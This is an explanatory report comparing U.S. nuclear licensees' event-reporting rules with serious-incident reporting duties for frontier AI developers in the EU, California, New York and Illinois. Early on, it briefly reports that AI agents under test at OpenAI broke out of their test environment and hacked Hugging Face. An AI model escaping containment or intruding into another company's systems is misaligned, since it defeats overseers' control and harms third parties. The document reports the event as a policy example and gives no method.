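# Event reporting by nuclear licensees and serious-incident reporting by frontier AI developers

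## What event reporting is for, and who has to report

Event reporting requires a company that runs a hazardous technology to tell a public authority when something has gone wrong or nearly has. Since 1980, operators of American nuclear power plants have had to report significant events by telephone to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Many of those events also require a detailed written report. Developers of the most capable AI models have had comparable duties in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. Such duties take effect in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027.

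The threshold for reporting is much lower for nuclear operators than for frontier AI developers. A reactor operator must telephone the NRC within four hours if the reactor's protection system inserts the control rods and stops the chain reaction (a scram), even if all the equipment worked and nobody was in danger. The NRC set that deadline in *Immediate Notification Requirements of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors* (1983). In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose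 it, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

A nuclear licensee has to report a safe shutdown, while a frontier AI developer does not have to report a real intrusion into another company. The rules differ partly because the reports serve different purposes, and partly because the regulators differ in how much they knew about the reactor or AI system beforehand.

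### Four purposes

The most urgent purpose of event reporting is emergency response. In *Information Notice No. 80-06* (1980), which announced the first telephone rule, the NRC wrote that its ability to make timely decisions about threats to the public depends heavily on how quickly operators report events. These first reports need to be fast, and the details can come later. For the most serious events, the 1980 rule required the plant to keep the phone line open until the NRC agreed to close it. In its 1983 notice, the NRC did not go below a one-hour deadline, because a shorter one might distract operators in the first critical minutes of an accident.

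A report can also help a regulator oversee a particular operator, because the event may be a symptom of an underlying problem. The NRC reasoned that unplanned radioactive releases should be rare, and that when one happens, there has been at least a moderate defect in the plant's design or in how its staff control it. Even if the amount released is harmless, the regulator wants to know about the defect reasonably soon. The NRC set a four-hour deadline for many such events because memories are still fresh then and the people who were there are probably still on shift to make the call.

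Learning across operators is slower. Little can be learned from one scram, but reports on a few hundred, including their causes, can show that the same type of valve keeps sticking at different plants. When utilities told the NRC in the early 1980s that scrams were "non-events", the agency disagreed, saying that information about scrams had already helped it identify safety problems. Reports for this purpose need to give the sequence of events, the part that failed, why it failed and how it was repaired. Nobody knows all of this four hours after the event, and waiting some weeks for it does no harm.

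The 1980 notice also treated public fear as a separate reason for reporting. The NRC had to tell people the extent of the threat, "if any", and calm them where there was none. This requires both speed and accuracy, which are hard to combine because the first account of an accident is often wrong.

California's legislature set out its reasons for SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, in findings at the head of the act, which the AI-law database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The reasons include informing public authorities promptly about "ongoing and emerging risks" and monitoring what AI does after its release. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws, since acting early on AI may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave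 people exposed. This too is a form of learning, but for legislators as much as for other developers. It requires evidence from events well short of catastrophe, and the report lists getting sufficient information on serious incidents to the government among the things California still needs to do.

### What a reactor licence contains

An American power reactor runs under a licence based on a large body of engineering documents. The company describes its plant and submits a safety analysis, in which it considers a set of imagined accidents (a large pipe breaks, the grid connection fails, a pump seizes) and calculates that in each case the fuel would stay cool enough and the radioactive material contained. The NRC reviews the analysis and approves the design. Afterwards, the company needs the NRC's permission to make changes that would undermine the analysis.

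The licence comes with technical specifications, which are the limits and conditions for running the plant. Some set physical limits, such as a maximum pressure in the reactor's cooling system. Others list equipment that must be working and how long the plant may run without it. For example, a plant with two emergency diesel generators, which supply power when the grid fails, commonly has 72 hours to repair one that stops working. If the repair takes longer, the operator must shut the reactor down.

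The grace period makes sense only because there is a second generator. Plants have duplicate sets of safety equipment, called trains. Each train has its own pumps, valves and power supply, and can perform a safety function, such as removing heat, on its own. Losing one train leaves the function intact and harms nobody, but it is still a definite loss of safety margin that anyone with the specifications can recognise.

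Because the licence already describes normal operation, the NRC can write rules for reporting departures from it, even those that cause no casualty or leak. A plant can exceed a limit, lose a train (one of a safety system's redundant sets of equipment), or turn out to be in a state that the safety analysis never covered (an unanalyzed condition). A protective system can also start up (an actuation).

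### From Three Mile Island to the rules of 1983

The telephone rule grew out of the March 28, 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted. Every operating plant first got a dedicated phone line in its control room that rang at the NRC's Operations Center when someone lifted the handset. The agency also asked plants, in bulletins and letters, to call within an hour whenever a reactor was not in "a controlled or expected condition of operation".

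Bulletins and letters had no legal force. According to the NRC's 1980 notice, operators in several instances did not immediately report significant events. The bulletins also had not described in enough detail which events to report. So on February 29, 1980, less than a year after the accident, the NRC introduced a binding rule, 10 CFR 50.72, and cited those failures among its reasons for skipping the usual public comment.

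The new rule named twelve types of event and required each to be reported within one hour. They ranged from sabotage and breaches of safety limits to strikes by security guards. Several made sense only for a licensed plant, such as a shutdown required by the technical specifications. But one kept the wording of the bulletins and covered any event that left the plant not "in a controlled or expected condition". It has no numerical threshold, so people who know how the plant ought to behave have to judge when it applies.

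In the NRC's authorization act for fiscal year 1980, Congress ordered the agency to add a condition to every power reactor's licence requiring the operator to notify the NRC immediately of any accident that could release fission products above the allowed limits. An operator that failed to do so could lose its licence. When the NRC implemented this, a few commenters objected that it could already enforce its regulations, and the agency replied that Congress had required the licence condition.

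By then the 1980 list had also produced many unimportant reports. Plants were reporting workers who went to hospital with chest pains, security computers that failed for a few minutes, and small rises on a vent monitor when radiation was 100,000 times below the limit. Some callers could not tell the NRC whether a rule required the call or they were making it as a courtesy. The revision of August 1983, in force from January 1, 1984, dropped such items and added a second deadline. Plants still had one hour to report declared emergencies and events that might become emergencies, but they now had four hours to report scrams and other less urgent events. The NRC later added an eight-hour deadline.

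A month earlier the agency had published 10 CFR 50.73, which requires a written licensee event report (LER), now due within 60 days of discovery. The agency reused that rule's wording and thresholds in the telephone rule where it could, so that operators would not have to learn two sets of terms. Requiring both reports avoids trading detail for speed, because the call gives prompt notice for emergency response and the LER later provides the detail needed to find causes and compare plants.

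### The four AI duties

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must report these incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet the reporting requirements. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the duty has applied since August 2, 2025 to models that reached the market on or after that date, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later, and providers of older models generally have until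 August 2, 2027 to comply.

California's duty is also in force. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It requires all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, to report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The reports go to Cal OES, whose portal also accepts reports from the public (*California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority. The state's public records law does not apply to the reports, so the public will have to rely on a yearly anonymized summary that Cal OES must produce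 from 2027.

New York's reporting duty will begin when the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and its final, amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state, and the amendment adopted California's computing and revenue thresholds. Frontier developers will report to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office can also write its own rules, which may require more information after an incident.

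Illinois's reporting requirement takes effect on the same day. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. It covers frontier developers above the same 10^26 threshold and requires them to report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Wilson Sonsini, in an alert on the Illinois law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) both give January 1, 2027 as the act's effective date, with the safety framework and audit duties following a year later. The incident reporting section has no later date of its own, so it takes effect with the act. Throughout 2027, Illinois will therefore require large developers to report incidents but won't yet require the framework that describes how they handle them.

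### Size in place of a licence

Whether any of these laws covers a company depends first on how much computing it uses to train a model. This is a practical test because a developer can usually work out the figure before training starts. California's Department of Technology, which must review the state's definitions every year, has to consider whether a threshold allows that and whether outsiders can verify it. But the figure determines only who must report. Knowing that a model took 10^26 operations to train doesn't help anyone work out how it ought to behave. A reactor operator has to report because it holds a licence, and that licence also describes the plant in its normal state.

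For AI developers, the closest equivalent to a nuclear licensee's safety analysis is the safety framework. Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own framework, chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and may change the document if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. No agency approves it. A developer that fails to follow its framework breaks the law, but the failure is not in itself a critical safety incident. One argument for leaving this work to the companies is that they hold much of the relevant expertise, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out. A government that fixed the design rules for AI today might well choose the wrong ones. But this arrangement leaves the reporting duty without an approved baseline to refer to.

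Illinois comes closest to requiring permission. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. But the statement covers matters such as the company's names, offices and major owners, so the requirement is a registration rather than a permit.

California may go further. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations that it expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards itself instead of leaving them to the companies, and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. None of this is law yet, but if it were, a developer could report that a model had departed from a named standard,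 much as a reactor operator cites a technical specification.

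## What makes an event at a reactor reportable

The telephone rule and the LER rule each list their triggers, the conditions that make an event reportable. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, has the current text of both, under *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* and *Licensee event report system*. A call under the telephone rule is known as an event notification. Only the trigger for radioactive releases gives a number to compare with a measured quantity. For most of the others, the operator compares the plant with the design and safety analysis that the NRC approved.

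Many of the triggers depend indirectly on numbers. For example, a reactor may scram because an instrument has reached a preset value. But that value is in the plant's own approved documents, and the reportable event is the scram. The table lists the triggers by kind. "No" means that a trigger does not require that type of report, though the same event may meet another trigger that does.

| Event or condition | Telephone call | LER | What the operator compares it with |
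|---|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | Yes | No | Emergency plan |
| Shutdown that the technical specifications require | When it begins | When it is complete | Technical specifications |
| Operation or condition that the specifications prohibit | No | Yes | Technical specifications |
| Deliberate departure from the specifications in an emergency | Yes | Yes | Technical specifications |
| Actuation of a listed protective system | If valid, and for any unplanned scram during a chain reaction | Yes, except for some invalid actuations | List of systems, and the plan for any test under way |
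| Serious degradation of the plant or a main safety barrier | Yes | Yes | Expected wear, engineering codes, leak limits |
| Unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades safety | Yes | Yes | Safety analysis |
| Anything that could have prevented a safety function | If still true at discovery | Yes | Safety analysis and specifications |
| One cause disabling several trains | No | Yes | Redundancy in the approved design |
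| Radioactive release | No | Above 20 times the concentration limit | Published numerical limit |
| Actual threat from weather, fire, toxic gas or a nearby accident | No | Yes | Judgement about plant safety |
| Major loss of the ability to assess or respond to an emergency | Yes | No | Emergency plan |
| Transport of a contaminated person to hospital | Yes | No | Nothing further |
| News release or notice to another agency about health, safety or the environment | Yes | No | Likely public or official concern |

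### Departures from the technical specifications

If an operator starts reducing power because the technical specifications require a shutdown, it must call the NRC. It must file an LER under this trigger only if the reactor reaches a shutdown state. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73*, a 2013 staff document usually called NUREG-1022, gives the example of a battery charger that failed a test while the plant was at full power. Plant workers could not repair it in the two hours allowed, so they began to shut down the reactor. They then repaired the charger and stopped the shutdown at 96 percent power. The plant had to call the NRC but did not have to file an LER.

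A licensee must also file an LER if the plant was in a condition that the specifications prohibit, even if nobody knew at the time. In another NUREG-1022 example, a routine test showed that a piece of standby equipment did not work. Workers had assembled it incorrectly during maintenance 30 days earlier. The specifications allowed seven days for repair and eight hours for shutdown, so the plant had been in breach for about three weeks. If the staff had found and corrected the mistake within the time allowed, the licensee would not have had to report it.

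This trigger depends on a length of time, which the specifications set separately for each piece of equipment. The NRC also has rules for deciding when a hidden fault began. If a test that finds a fault was done on schedule, the operator may assume the fault arose at the time of the test, unless firm evidence shows it is older. This keeps routine test failures out of the reporting system. If the test was late, the operator must assume the fault began on the day the test was due.

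Three kinds of breach are not reportable. The first is a breach of an administrative specification, such as one on how the company organises its staff. The second is a late test, if the equipment then passes it. The third is a breach of a specification that the NRC had relaxed before anyone discovered the breach.

Operators may also deliberately break a specification in an emergency, under 10 CFR 50.54(x), if they must act at once to protect people and see no adequate way to do so within the specifications. They must report doing so both by telephone and in an LER.

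### Valid and invalid actuation

Protective systems exist to deal with significant events, so the NRC wants to know when one of these systems starts up. NUREG-1022 bases this on the premises that the systems should work when needed and should not be needed often or without good reason. A scram is therefore reportable even if everything worked.

eCFR's text of the telephone rule lists the systems. They include the reactor protection system, emergency core cooling, the valves that seal the containment building, containment sprays and the emergency diesel generators. The list for LERs adds emergency cooling-water systems that do not normally run.

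An actuation is valid if it results from a valid signal or if an operator starts the system intentionally. A signal is valid if it results from actual plant conditions that meet the requirements for starting the system. Any other actuation, such as one caused by a faulty circuit, is invalid.

NUREG-1022 illustrates this distinction with two cases. In the first, operators at a boiling water reactor were setting up its shutdown cooling when the water level in the vessel fell for unknown reasons. The protection system produced a scram signal, although the control rods were already in the core. The licensee still had to call the NRC and write an LER, because a sensor had measured the actual water level at the setpoint, the value at which the system acts. In the second case, a false signal actuated the protection system of a reactor with no fuel in it. Nothing moved, because the staff had properly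 taken the control rod drives out of service, and the event was not reportable.

Nothing physical happened in the core in either case. The first was reportable because the plant had actually reached a condition that required protection.

A valid actuation can have a trivial cause. In one event, a technician doing a calibration accidentally caused a short circuit. This cut power to an essential electrical supply, and an emergency diesel generator started. The actuation was valid because the supply really had lost power.

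A scram while the chain reaction is running requires a telephone call within hours, even if the signal was false. Other invalid actuations do not, but they must be reported within 60 days, either in an LER or by telephone, unless the system was properly out of service or had already performed its function. If a false signal reveals a defect that would have stopped the system from working, the defect may be reportable under another trigger.

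The rules also exempt actuations that are part of a planned test or operation. For instance, some plants end a normal shutdown by scramming the reactor from low power, and they need not report it. In one case, two pumps that circulate water through a reactor stopped, and the staff scrammed the reactor, as the plant's written procedure for that situation required. The operator called the NRC to report the scram but later withdrew the report, apparently because it thought that following a procedure made the scram a planned one. The NRC staff disagreed because the procedure was a response to the pump failure, not part of normal operation.

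The licensee must also call if real plant conditions require emergency cooling water to enter the reactor and none does, because a part has failed or an operator has locked out the pumps.

### Serious degradation and unanalyzed conditions

A reactor has three main barriers between its radioactive material and the outside world: the metal cladding around the fuel, the walls of the reactor's cooling system, and the containment. Serious degradation of any of them is reportable. Engineering codes and the technical specifications set numerical standards for some kinds of damage, such as flaws in welds and leaks from the containment. For fuel cladding, the operator compares the damage with what it expected. At one plant, measurements of radioactivity in the cooling water suggested that between 6 and 12 fuel rods had failed. When staff inspected the fuel after shutdown, they found about 300 rods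 with holes, in 136 of the 157 fuel assemblies. Metal debris from an earlier repair had worn through the cladding. The event was reportable because the failures were widespread and far more numerous than expected.

An unanalyzed condition is harder to recognise. Taken literally, the term would cover a great deal, because a large plant nearly always has something out of service, and two unrelated items may be out at once in a combination the safety analysis never considered. When the NRC wrote the rules in 1983, it said it did not want reports of such cases unless the items had related functions or the combination significantly compromised safety. It also excluded minor variations in individual readings.

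The current guidance is the NRC's second supplement to NUREG-1022, published in September 2024. It gives five examples of reportable conditions:

- Pockets of gas or steam have built up in a cooling system and could stop it from removing enough heat from the core.
- Similar pockets in the thin pipes that lead to instruments produce false readings, which could mislead operators about the state of the plant.
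- A system that is supposed to survive any single failure would not have performed its safety function.
- Fire barriers are missing, so one fire could reach both trains of the equipment that shuts the reactor down safely.
- Several items with related functions, perhaps in different systems, are out of service, and a safety function could fail as a result.

The false readings matter because the safety analysis depends partly on what operators will do, and they will do the wrong thing if their instruments mislead them. The licensee need not report the pockets in the cooling system if an earlier analysis has found pockets of that kind to be harmless. The same physical state can therefore be reportable at one plant and not at another, depending on what earlier analysis has shown.

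The 2024 supplement is somewhat narrower than the 2013 text it replaced. Under the older guidance, a system was reportable if it was found not to meet the requirement to survive a single failure. The supplement refers instead to a system that would have failed to perform its safety function. It also omits an instruction to operators, based on the 1983 notice, to report when in doubt, and it exempts conditions that follow naturally from the approved design or from normal wear. The NRC wrote the supplement partly in response to a 2018 industry petition, which called for an end to all telephone reports for non-emergency events, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021).

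### Safety functions that could have failed

Licensees must also report any event or condition that "could have prevented" a safety function from being carried out. The rules list four such functions: shutting down the reactor and keeping it safely shut down, removing the heat the fuel still produces after shutdown, controlling the release of radioactive material, and mitigating an accident. An event can be reportable even if the plant never needed to use the safety system involved. NUREG-1022 requires only a reasonable expectation that the function would have failed.

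On its own, this would require a report every time an important pump broke down. The rules therefore exempt the failure of an individual component if redundant equipment in the same system was working and could have done the job.

NUREG-1022 illustrates the exemption with a switch that monitors pressure in a main steam line. During a routine test at full operation, the switch acted at 853 pounds per square inch, 13 above the limit in the plant's licence (a technical specification of 825 plus a tolerance of 15). It had drifted out of adjustment. The drift of this one switch was not reportable, because the redundant switches were working and the plant was still protected. But the plant used the same type of switch in several other safety systems. If the drift was a general problem with that type, it would be reportable, because the other switches might fail in the same way.

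The exemption applies only if the redundant equipment is in the same system, so an operator must report the loss of its emergency diesel generators even if the grid is supplying power. Some systems have only one train, such as the high-pressure system that injects cooling water into a boiling water reactor. Operators must report the loss of that train even where the specifications let the plant run without it for a while.

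The operator also has to consider why the component failed. Suppose a standby pump seizes in a test and the staff find the wrong lubricant in it. They open the other pump and find the same lubricant. The second pump has never failed, but it is reasonable to assume that it would have, so the event is reportable.

Operators have sometimes missed the connection between failures. In a case that the NRC publicised in 1985, one control rod stuck during a test. Later tests found three more rods that would not go into the core and eleven that hesitated before moving. The operator treated each as a separate random failure, which would have made none of them reportable. In fact, oil had got into the compressed air supply and was damaging the valves that control the rods. The NRC holds that multiple failures of redundant components make an event reportable, even if nobody yet knows the cause.

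### One cause, several trains

The safety analysis relies on redundant trains failing independently. Two further triggers, both for LERs only, apply when a single cause makes this assumption false.

One reporting criterion covers a single cause that disables two independent trains in one system, or at least one train in each of several systems. It applies even if a third train is still available. At one site, barnacles and other marine growth reduced the flow from an emergency cooling-water pump, and three days later staff found the same problem in a second pump. They cleaned both pumps and returned them to service. The event was reportable because marine growth had disabled two pumps that were supposed to be independent.

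The other trigger covers a single cause that could have stopped trains in different systems from performing a safety function. It has an exception for dependencies that are a "natural or expected consequence of the approved plant design". For example, if the NRC approved a design in which two trains share a power supply, it already knows that both will fail if the supply fails. Normal wear is also exempt. If heat exchangers in two systems both need cleaning, the operator does not have to report it as long as the amount of dirt is within the range expected under the maintenance programme.

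### Faults found on paper

An operator may have to report a fault when every piece of equipment has worked so far. NUREG-1022 describes a hypothetical design review of a plant's auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators when the normal supply fails. The engineers trace the following sequence:

1. The plant loses power from the grid.
2. This cuts off the compressed air that controls certain valves.
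3. Without air, the valves that regulate auxiliary feedwater could open fully.
4. If a main steam line has also broken, pressure in the steam generator is low and too much water flows through.
5. The pumps' electric motors overload and switch themselves off.

The operator must file an LER even though none of this has happened. The pumps could not have done their job in one of the accidents they are meant to handle, so they count as inoperable, and they have been inoperable for longer than the technical specifications allow. A separate steam-driven pump is unaffected, but that makes no difference under the trigger for prohibited conditions.

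In a similar case, engineers found that liquid trapped in pipes that pass through the containment wall could expand in the heat after an accident and put more pressure on the pipes than they could withstand. The original designers had not considered this. The problem was reportable because one oversight affected several safety systems.

NUREG-1022 makes no distinction between faults that engineers find in a document review and faults that show up in the plant. Operators must report the system interactions they find during ordinary work, but the NRC does not require them to search specially for every possible interaction. Engineers can report such faults before an accident because a design document states what the equipment must be able to do, so they can show that it falls short.

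### Releases above a numerical limit

A licensee must file an LER if a release to the air produces a concentration outside the controlled area that, averaged over an hour, is more than 20 times the limit in the NRC's radiation protection rules. The same multiple applies to liquids at the point where they enter a river, lake or other public water, except for tritium and dissolved noble gases.

A release shorter than an hour counts as if it had been spread over the whole hour, so an operator divides the concentration from a 15-minute release by four. For a longer release it uses the highest 60-minute average. If a gas contains several radioactive substances, the operator divides the concentration C of each by its own limit L and adds the results. The release is reportable if

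C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … > 20.

In one NUREG-1022 example, an operator left a valve open during maintenance, and krypton and xenon escaped from a storage tank. The ratios for the two gases added up to more than 20, so the event was reportable.

Even this trigger depends partly on a model, because operators estimate the concentration beyond the site using average weather data for the year rather than the actual wind on the day of the release. The NRC set the threshold lower than in its general rules on radiation incidents because it is mainly interested in the defect behind a release.

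### Threats, emergencies and news releases

Some triggers leave much more to judgement. An LER is due if a natural event or a nearby accident poses an actual threat to the plant's safety, or seriously hampers the staff in keeping it safe. For tornadoes, NUREG-1022 says that "there are no prescribed limits", so the operator considers the size, location and path. A major forest fire that clearly threatens the plant is reportable, but a small brush fire in a remote corner of the site is not. The same test applies to fires, toxic gas and radioactive releases inside the plant. To decide whether an event has hampered the staff, the operator can ask whether they could have sealed off the room for a substantial time and still run the plant safely.

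Operators must also telephone when they declare an emergency under their emergency plan, which has four classes of increasing severity. They must do the same after a major loss of their ability to assess an emergency, get outside help or communicate with officials. Such a loss does no damage by itself, but it would leave people unprepared for an accident. Losing one computer display in the control room may not count as a major loss, but losing it along with other indicators does if the staff could no longer follow the course of an accident.

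The NRC expects each operator to set a threshold for reporting lost warning sirens that suits its surroundings, because losing 10 percent of them in a densely populated area could matter more than losing half in a sparsely populated one. The NRC later accepted more specific criteria for this whole group of losses. Lewin (2014), in *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72(b)(3)(xiii)*, endorsed an industry guide that reduces the need for engineering judgement.

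Under the news-release trigger, an operator must call the NRC if it plans a news release about an event related to health, safety or the environment, or tells another government agency about one, whatever the state of the reactor. The NRC wants to have accurate information for the questions it expects from the public and the press. After a man drowned in a plant's discharge canal while fishing, the operator had to call because of the death on site, the news coverage and its calls to the police and Coast Guard. Another operator found an endangered sea turtle at its water intake and told two wildlife agencies, so it had to tell the NRC as well. Small oil spills and faulty lights on a chimney do not qualify. A routine release of radioactivity does not normally qualify either, but it does if it receives media attention.

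The operator must also call the NRC when a contaminated person goes to hospital for treatment, even if the injury has nothing to do with radiation. One worker hurt his back lifting a tool in a contaminated area, and the staff could not check his back for contamination before he left. The operator called the NRC at once, and only the worker's clothing turned out to be contaminated. NUREG-1022 treats the call as correct.

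### Behaviour that nobody understands

Paragraph (c) of 10 CFR 50.72 requires an operator to keep the NRC informed after the first call, while the event continues. The operator must report immediately if the plant gets worse. It must also report the results of its assessments, whether its response is working, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood" (paragraph (c)(2)(iii)).

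This paragraph of the regulation requires operators to report plant behaviour they cannot explain. It sets no threshold and lists no systems, and the operator does not need to show that the behaviour is dangerous or have a theory about it. These reports help the NRC judge for itself whether the reactor is safe and likely to remain so. If an operator passed on only what it had worked out, the agency would have too confident a picture of the plant.

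The duty to report strange behaviour applies only during an event that the operator has already had to report. The 1980 rule made a plant outside "a controlled or expected condition" reportable for that reason alone, but the present list has no such trigger.

A more general duty partly fills the gap. Under 10 CFR 50.9(b), an operator that identifies information with a significant implication for public health and safety must notify the NRC within two working days, unless another rule already requires it to report the information. This could cover a discovery that nobody had thought to list. But an operator could avoid the duty by never deciding that anything was significant. The NRC's answer, which NUREG-1022 repeats, is that an operator's actions, such as putting effort into evaluating the information, can be evidence that it considered the matter significant.

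### Reactors without a standard list of systems

The list of protective systems in 10 CFR 50.72 fits the reactors that existed when the NRC wrote it. It has separate entries for pressurized water reactors and boiling water reactors, and one for the hydroelectric equipment that supplies backup power at one plant, Oconee in South Carolina. A reactor cooled by helium or molten salt might have few of these systems, or might rely on natural processes that run without being started.

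On March 30, the NRC (2026) published Part 53, a new set of rules for reactors of any technology. Its telephone rule, 10 CFR 53.1630, appears in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*. This rule keeps the trigger for scrams during a chain reaction but replaces the list of other systems with a trigger for any unplanned movement, change of state or chemical interaction involving a significant amount of radioactive material within the plant.

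The operator of such a plant therefore looks at what happened to the hazardous material, regardless of which system was supposed to control it. If fuel melts when it should be solid, or radioactive salt leaks from one vessel into another, the event can be reportable even if no protective system started and nothing escaped from the building. This approach works for designs that the NRC has not yet seen. But it is less precise than a list of named systems, because the rule gives no figure for a "significant amount". Operators will have to decide what the phrase means for their own design.

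The trigger for unanalyzed conditions remains in a modified form, covering a condition "not analyzed under § 53.450", which requires the operator to analyse the plant's safety. The NRC still relies on each plant having its own analysis, even though it could do without a common list of parts.

The new telephone rule omits several other triggers, including those for a safety function that could have failed, a contaminated person taken to hospital and a news release. Licensees must still report behaviour that is not understood, but now only when the information is "important".

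### Changes since July 2026

The eCFR texts of 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73 date from July 9 and July 16, 2026. In September, the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor regulations that would "update requirements for reporting nonemergency events" (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The public was to have 30 days to comment after the proposal appeared in the Federal Register.

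That proposal had not become final by October 22. On that day the NRC announced a different rule, which *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes as the first major change to the agency's reactor regulations to be finalised under Executive Order 14300, which also led to the September proposal. The October rule amends Parts 50 and 53 but does not concern event reporting. The NRC says the rule is meant to make it easier to use government work on demonstration reactors in licensing reviews.

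## What makes an AI incident reportable in the European Union

The EU AI Act has no approved baseline like a reactor's, so its trigger is mainly a list of harms. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is a serious incident if it "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the following:

- (a) a death, or serious damage to someone's health
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
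- (c) an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

A reactor operator must report a fault that "could have prevented" a safety function. Article 3(49) has no equivalent for harm that could have happened but didn't. Other EU laws do require reports in such cases. For example, the NIS2 Directive, on the security of networks and information systems, requires essential services to report incidents capable of causing severe disruption, even if they have not yet done so.

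### Two duties with one definition

Two reporting duties depend on the definition of a serious incident. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report them to the AI Office. If a hiring tool runs on such a model, one incident could require reports from both the company that sells the tool and the company that made the model.

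Only the duty on models has taken effect. Amendments to the Act entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The rules for high-risk systems built into other products, such as machinery, now start on August 2, 2028, according to the trade body Leaseurope. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains in its recitals that the rules were postponed because technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late.

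The European Commission had already drafted guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, and took comments until November 7. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2, 2026. The guidance appears to remain a draft, since the Commission's page offers only the 2025 text. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* expressly does not cover the reporting duty on model providers, but it is still the Commission's most detailed interpretation of the wording that duty shares with Article 73.

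### How serious the harm must be

In the draft, serious harm to health includes life-threatening illness, impairment of the body (even if temporary), a stay in hospital, and psychological illness that keeps a person from significant life activities.

To be reportable in its own right, a disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include contaminated water, patient records that nobody can reconstruct, and a power substation that would take years to replace. On this reading, a day-long national blackout would not qualify if engineers restored the supply and nothing was permanently lost. It would be reportable only if it led to another listed harm, such as a death. A provider that cannot yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible should still file an initial report.

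The definition does not require harm to fundamental rights to be serious, so a literal reading could make a single unlawful decision about one person a serious incident. The Commission reads the definition more narrowly and would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere, on a large scale, with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Its concern is that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. The NRC shortened its list in 1983 for much the same reason.

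Harm to property is the only one of the four for which the draft gives a numerical threshold. Damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose. The cost should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price, but it is not decisive. For harm to the environment, the provider considers the extent of the damage, how long it will last and whether it is reversible.

### Malfunctions and indirect causes

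The Act does not define "incident". The Commission's draft treats it as an unplanned deviation in performance. A malfunction is a failure to work as intended, or to perform as well as the provider's technical documentation states. The Commission does not strictly separate incidents from malfunctions, and its examples of both are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour".

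This part of the definition comes closest to the reactor rules, because it compares the system with a document. But the provider writes the document, and a departure from it is reportable only if one of the listed harms follows. That fits poorly with the draft's first stated aim for Article 73, an early warning system that identifies harmful patterns. A hundred similar malfunctions can form a pattern, but providers need not report any of them until one causes serious harm.

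The phrase "directly or indirectly" widens the definition again. An incident causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have, even if another person's decision comes in between. If a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on the result and gives the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly led to the patient's injury. A faulty credit score also leads indirectly to harm if a bank refuses someone a loan because of it.

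The draft counts only harm that arises while people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways, so it excludes harm that results from a user's own unexpected error. This limit works for a tool that reads X-rays but would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which people use for almost anything.

### From systems to models

An AI model is the trained network, and a system is a product built on it, such as a chatbot with its interface and filters. Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires providers of models to report serious incidents, but the Act defines that term only for systems, in Article 3(49).

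The Commission acknowledges the gap in its draft on Article 73 and refers model providers to two other documents. One is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), under which an incident or malfunction of a model is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the four harms.

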